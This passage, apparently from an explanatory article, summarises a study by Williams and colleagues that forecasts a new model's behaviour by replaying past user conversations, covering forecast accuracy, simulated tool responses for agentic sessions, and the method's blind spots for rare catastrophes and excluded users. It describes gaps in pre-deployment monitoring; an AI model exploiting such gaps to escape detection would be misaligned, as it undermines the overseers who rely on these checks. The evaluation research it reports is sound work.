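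The forecasts of rates were less accurate. They were usually within a factor of two to five, but the rate of calculator use in GPT-5.4 was 21 times the forecast. Over all 20 categories, the forecasts for that model were no better than assuming no change from the previous model, though they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Most of the largest errors came from technical differences between the replay system and the real service, and without those the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is a fairly good sign for the method, since engineers can fix such differences.

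Replaying is harder when the model acts as an agent, because its actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate tool responses in coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. At first, a discriminator mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only copies of online services.

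Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. Forecasts based on WildChat, a set of public conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

The method provides little information about the rarest and most serious failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations. A replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. Their search for new kinds of misbehaviour had a similar limit. They assumed the audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 samples, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, finding nothing gives an upper bound on the rate of about 20/n (roughly 0.003%) instead of 3/n. At ChatGPT's scale, a failure below that rate could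 still happen many times a day.

Dangerous users may also be missing from the data. The study left out temporary chats, business accounts, developers' programs, conversations with attachments, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Someone planning an attack has good reasons to be in one of these groups.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it, which is importance weighting with known weights. Suppose a classifier that needs little compute marks 1% of conversations as risky, and 90% of the catastrophes happen in that 1%. A million replays of risky conversations would then contain about nine catastrophes, compared with 0.1 in a million replays of randomly chosen conversations, and each would count for a hundredth as much. But the developer would need 100 million stored conversations to find a million risky ones,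 and the replays would miss catastrophes in conversations that the classifier didn't mark. The developer would also learn little about dangers that come with a new ability, because users of the earlier models had no reason to ask for it.
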